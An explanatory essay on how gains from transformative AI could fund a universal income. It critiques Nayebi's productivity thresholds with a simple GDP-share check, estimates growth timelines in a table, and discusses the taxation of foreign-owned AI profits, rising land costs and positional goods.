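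Capital is much more concentrated than wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for ownership of public companies' shares. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, that 40% of Americans have no meaningful investment in capital markets. At a 5% return after inflation, a person would need $1 million of capital to live on $50,000 a year.

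Growiec and colleagues argue that, after full automation, only policies aimed at capital would reduce inequality for long. Software is easy to copy, so most income would go to the owners of the computers and robots that run it. Governments could give everyone a share of that capital, or tax it and pay a universal basic income that rises with capital income. Revenue from wage taxes would shrink relative to the economy.

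### What a universal income would take

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) estimates how productive AI must be to fund a payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. The main calculation assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks, that σ is 0.66 and that running costs take 60% of AI's income. If the government captures 14.5% of the rest, about the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits, AI must be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation. If it captures a third, AI must be 3.2 times as productive.

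The figure of 5.6 fails a simple check. Even if AI earned the whole of GDP, 40% would remain after running costs, and capturing 14.5% of that would yield only 5.8% of GDP, so no level of productivity could fund a payment of 11%. If a third of the remainder were captured instead, AI would have to earn 83% of GDP to fund the payment. Nayebi's formula leaves out this limit because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed, which allows AI's income to exceed GDP.

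The way the model represents better AI is also a problem. When σ is below 1, more productive machines normally earn a smaller share of income, which is the Baumol effect. In Nayebi's model they earn a larger share, and total output falls as machines improve if the amounts of capital and labour stay the same. The thresholds of 5.6 and 3.2 therefore can't be used as estimates, but it still holds more generally that a government can make up for less capable AI by capturing more of its income.

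A simpler calculation keeps the payment fixed in today's money while the economy grows. If output rises tenfold and the population stays the same, paying each adult $12,000 would cost 1.1% of GDP instead of 11%. Replacing all of today's employee pay would cost 5% instead of 50%. The table uses Nayebi's figures for running costs and public capture, and assumes that AI earns half of GDP.

| Payment | Share captured | Required rise in output | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth |
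|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 per adult | 14.5% | 3.8-fold | 67 | 14 |
| $12,000 per adult | 33% | 1.7-fold | 26 | 5 |
| All of today's employee pay | 14.5% | 17-fold | 143 | 30 |
| All of today's employee pay | 33% | 7.5-fold | 102 | 21 |

AI's earnings are far below half of GDP today, so these dates are too early unless that share rises quickly. The dates could also be too late, because running costs might fall well below 60% and governments could also use existing taxes. For the larger payment, raising public capture to a third would bring the date forward by about 40 years at 2% growth but only nine at 10%.

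Some countries would find it much harder to collect the money. If a country buys its AI services from abroad, most of the profits may go to foreign companies that it can't easily tax. Public ownership is an alternative to taxation. Norway has invested its government's oil revenue in a national fund, and a government could similarly buy shares in AI companies or data centres.

### Land and status

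A payment that covers someone's consumption today might not cover the same consumption later, because machines can't make more of some things, such as land. Suppose someone receives $50,000 a year and spends $10,000 of it on the land under their home. If everyone else's income rises tenfold and people keep spending the same share of their income on land, the same plot will cost $100,000 a year. The payment would still cover food and clothes, but not the home. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and other goods is below 1, land prices would rise even faster than incomes.

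Restrepo replies that people own land and other scarce resources as well as their labour, so their combined income would not fall. That is true of the total, but it doesn't help someone who rents. A universal income would have to rise with average income, or with land prices, to let people without property stay where they live. Building upwards and improving transport would reduce the problem by making more homes available where people want to live.

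Status is even harder to supply. Keynes distinguished needs people feel regardless of what others have, such as hunger, from the wish to be superior to others. He thought growth could satisfy the first but that the second might be insatiable. Thompson and colleagues point out that standard growth models leave out positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than other people. If everyone's income doubles, places at the most prestigious university and houses with the best view are still limited.

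Competition for such goods could keep people working even after machines had met all their other needs. Someone with a comfortable universal income might take a job to outbid a neighbour, and the neighbour might then do the same. Higher productivity wouldn't end that contest, because winning takes more money than the other bidders have.
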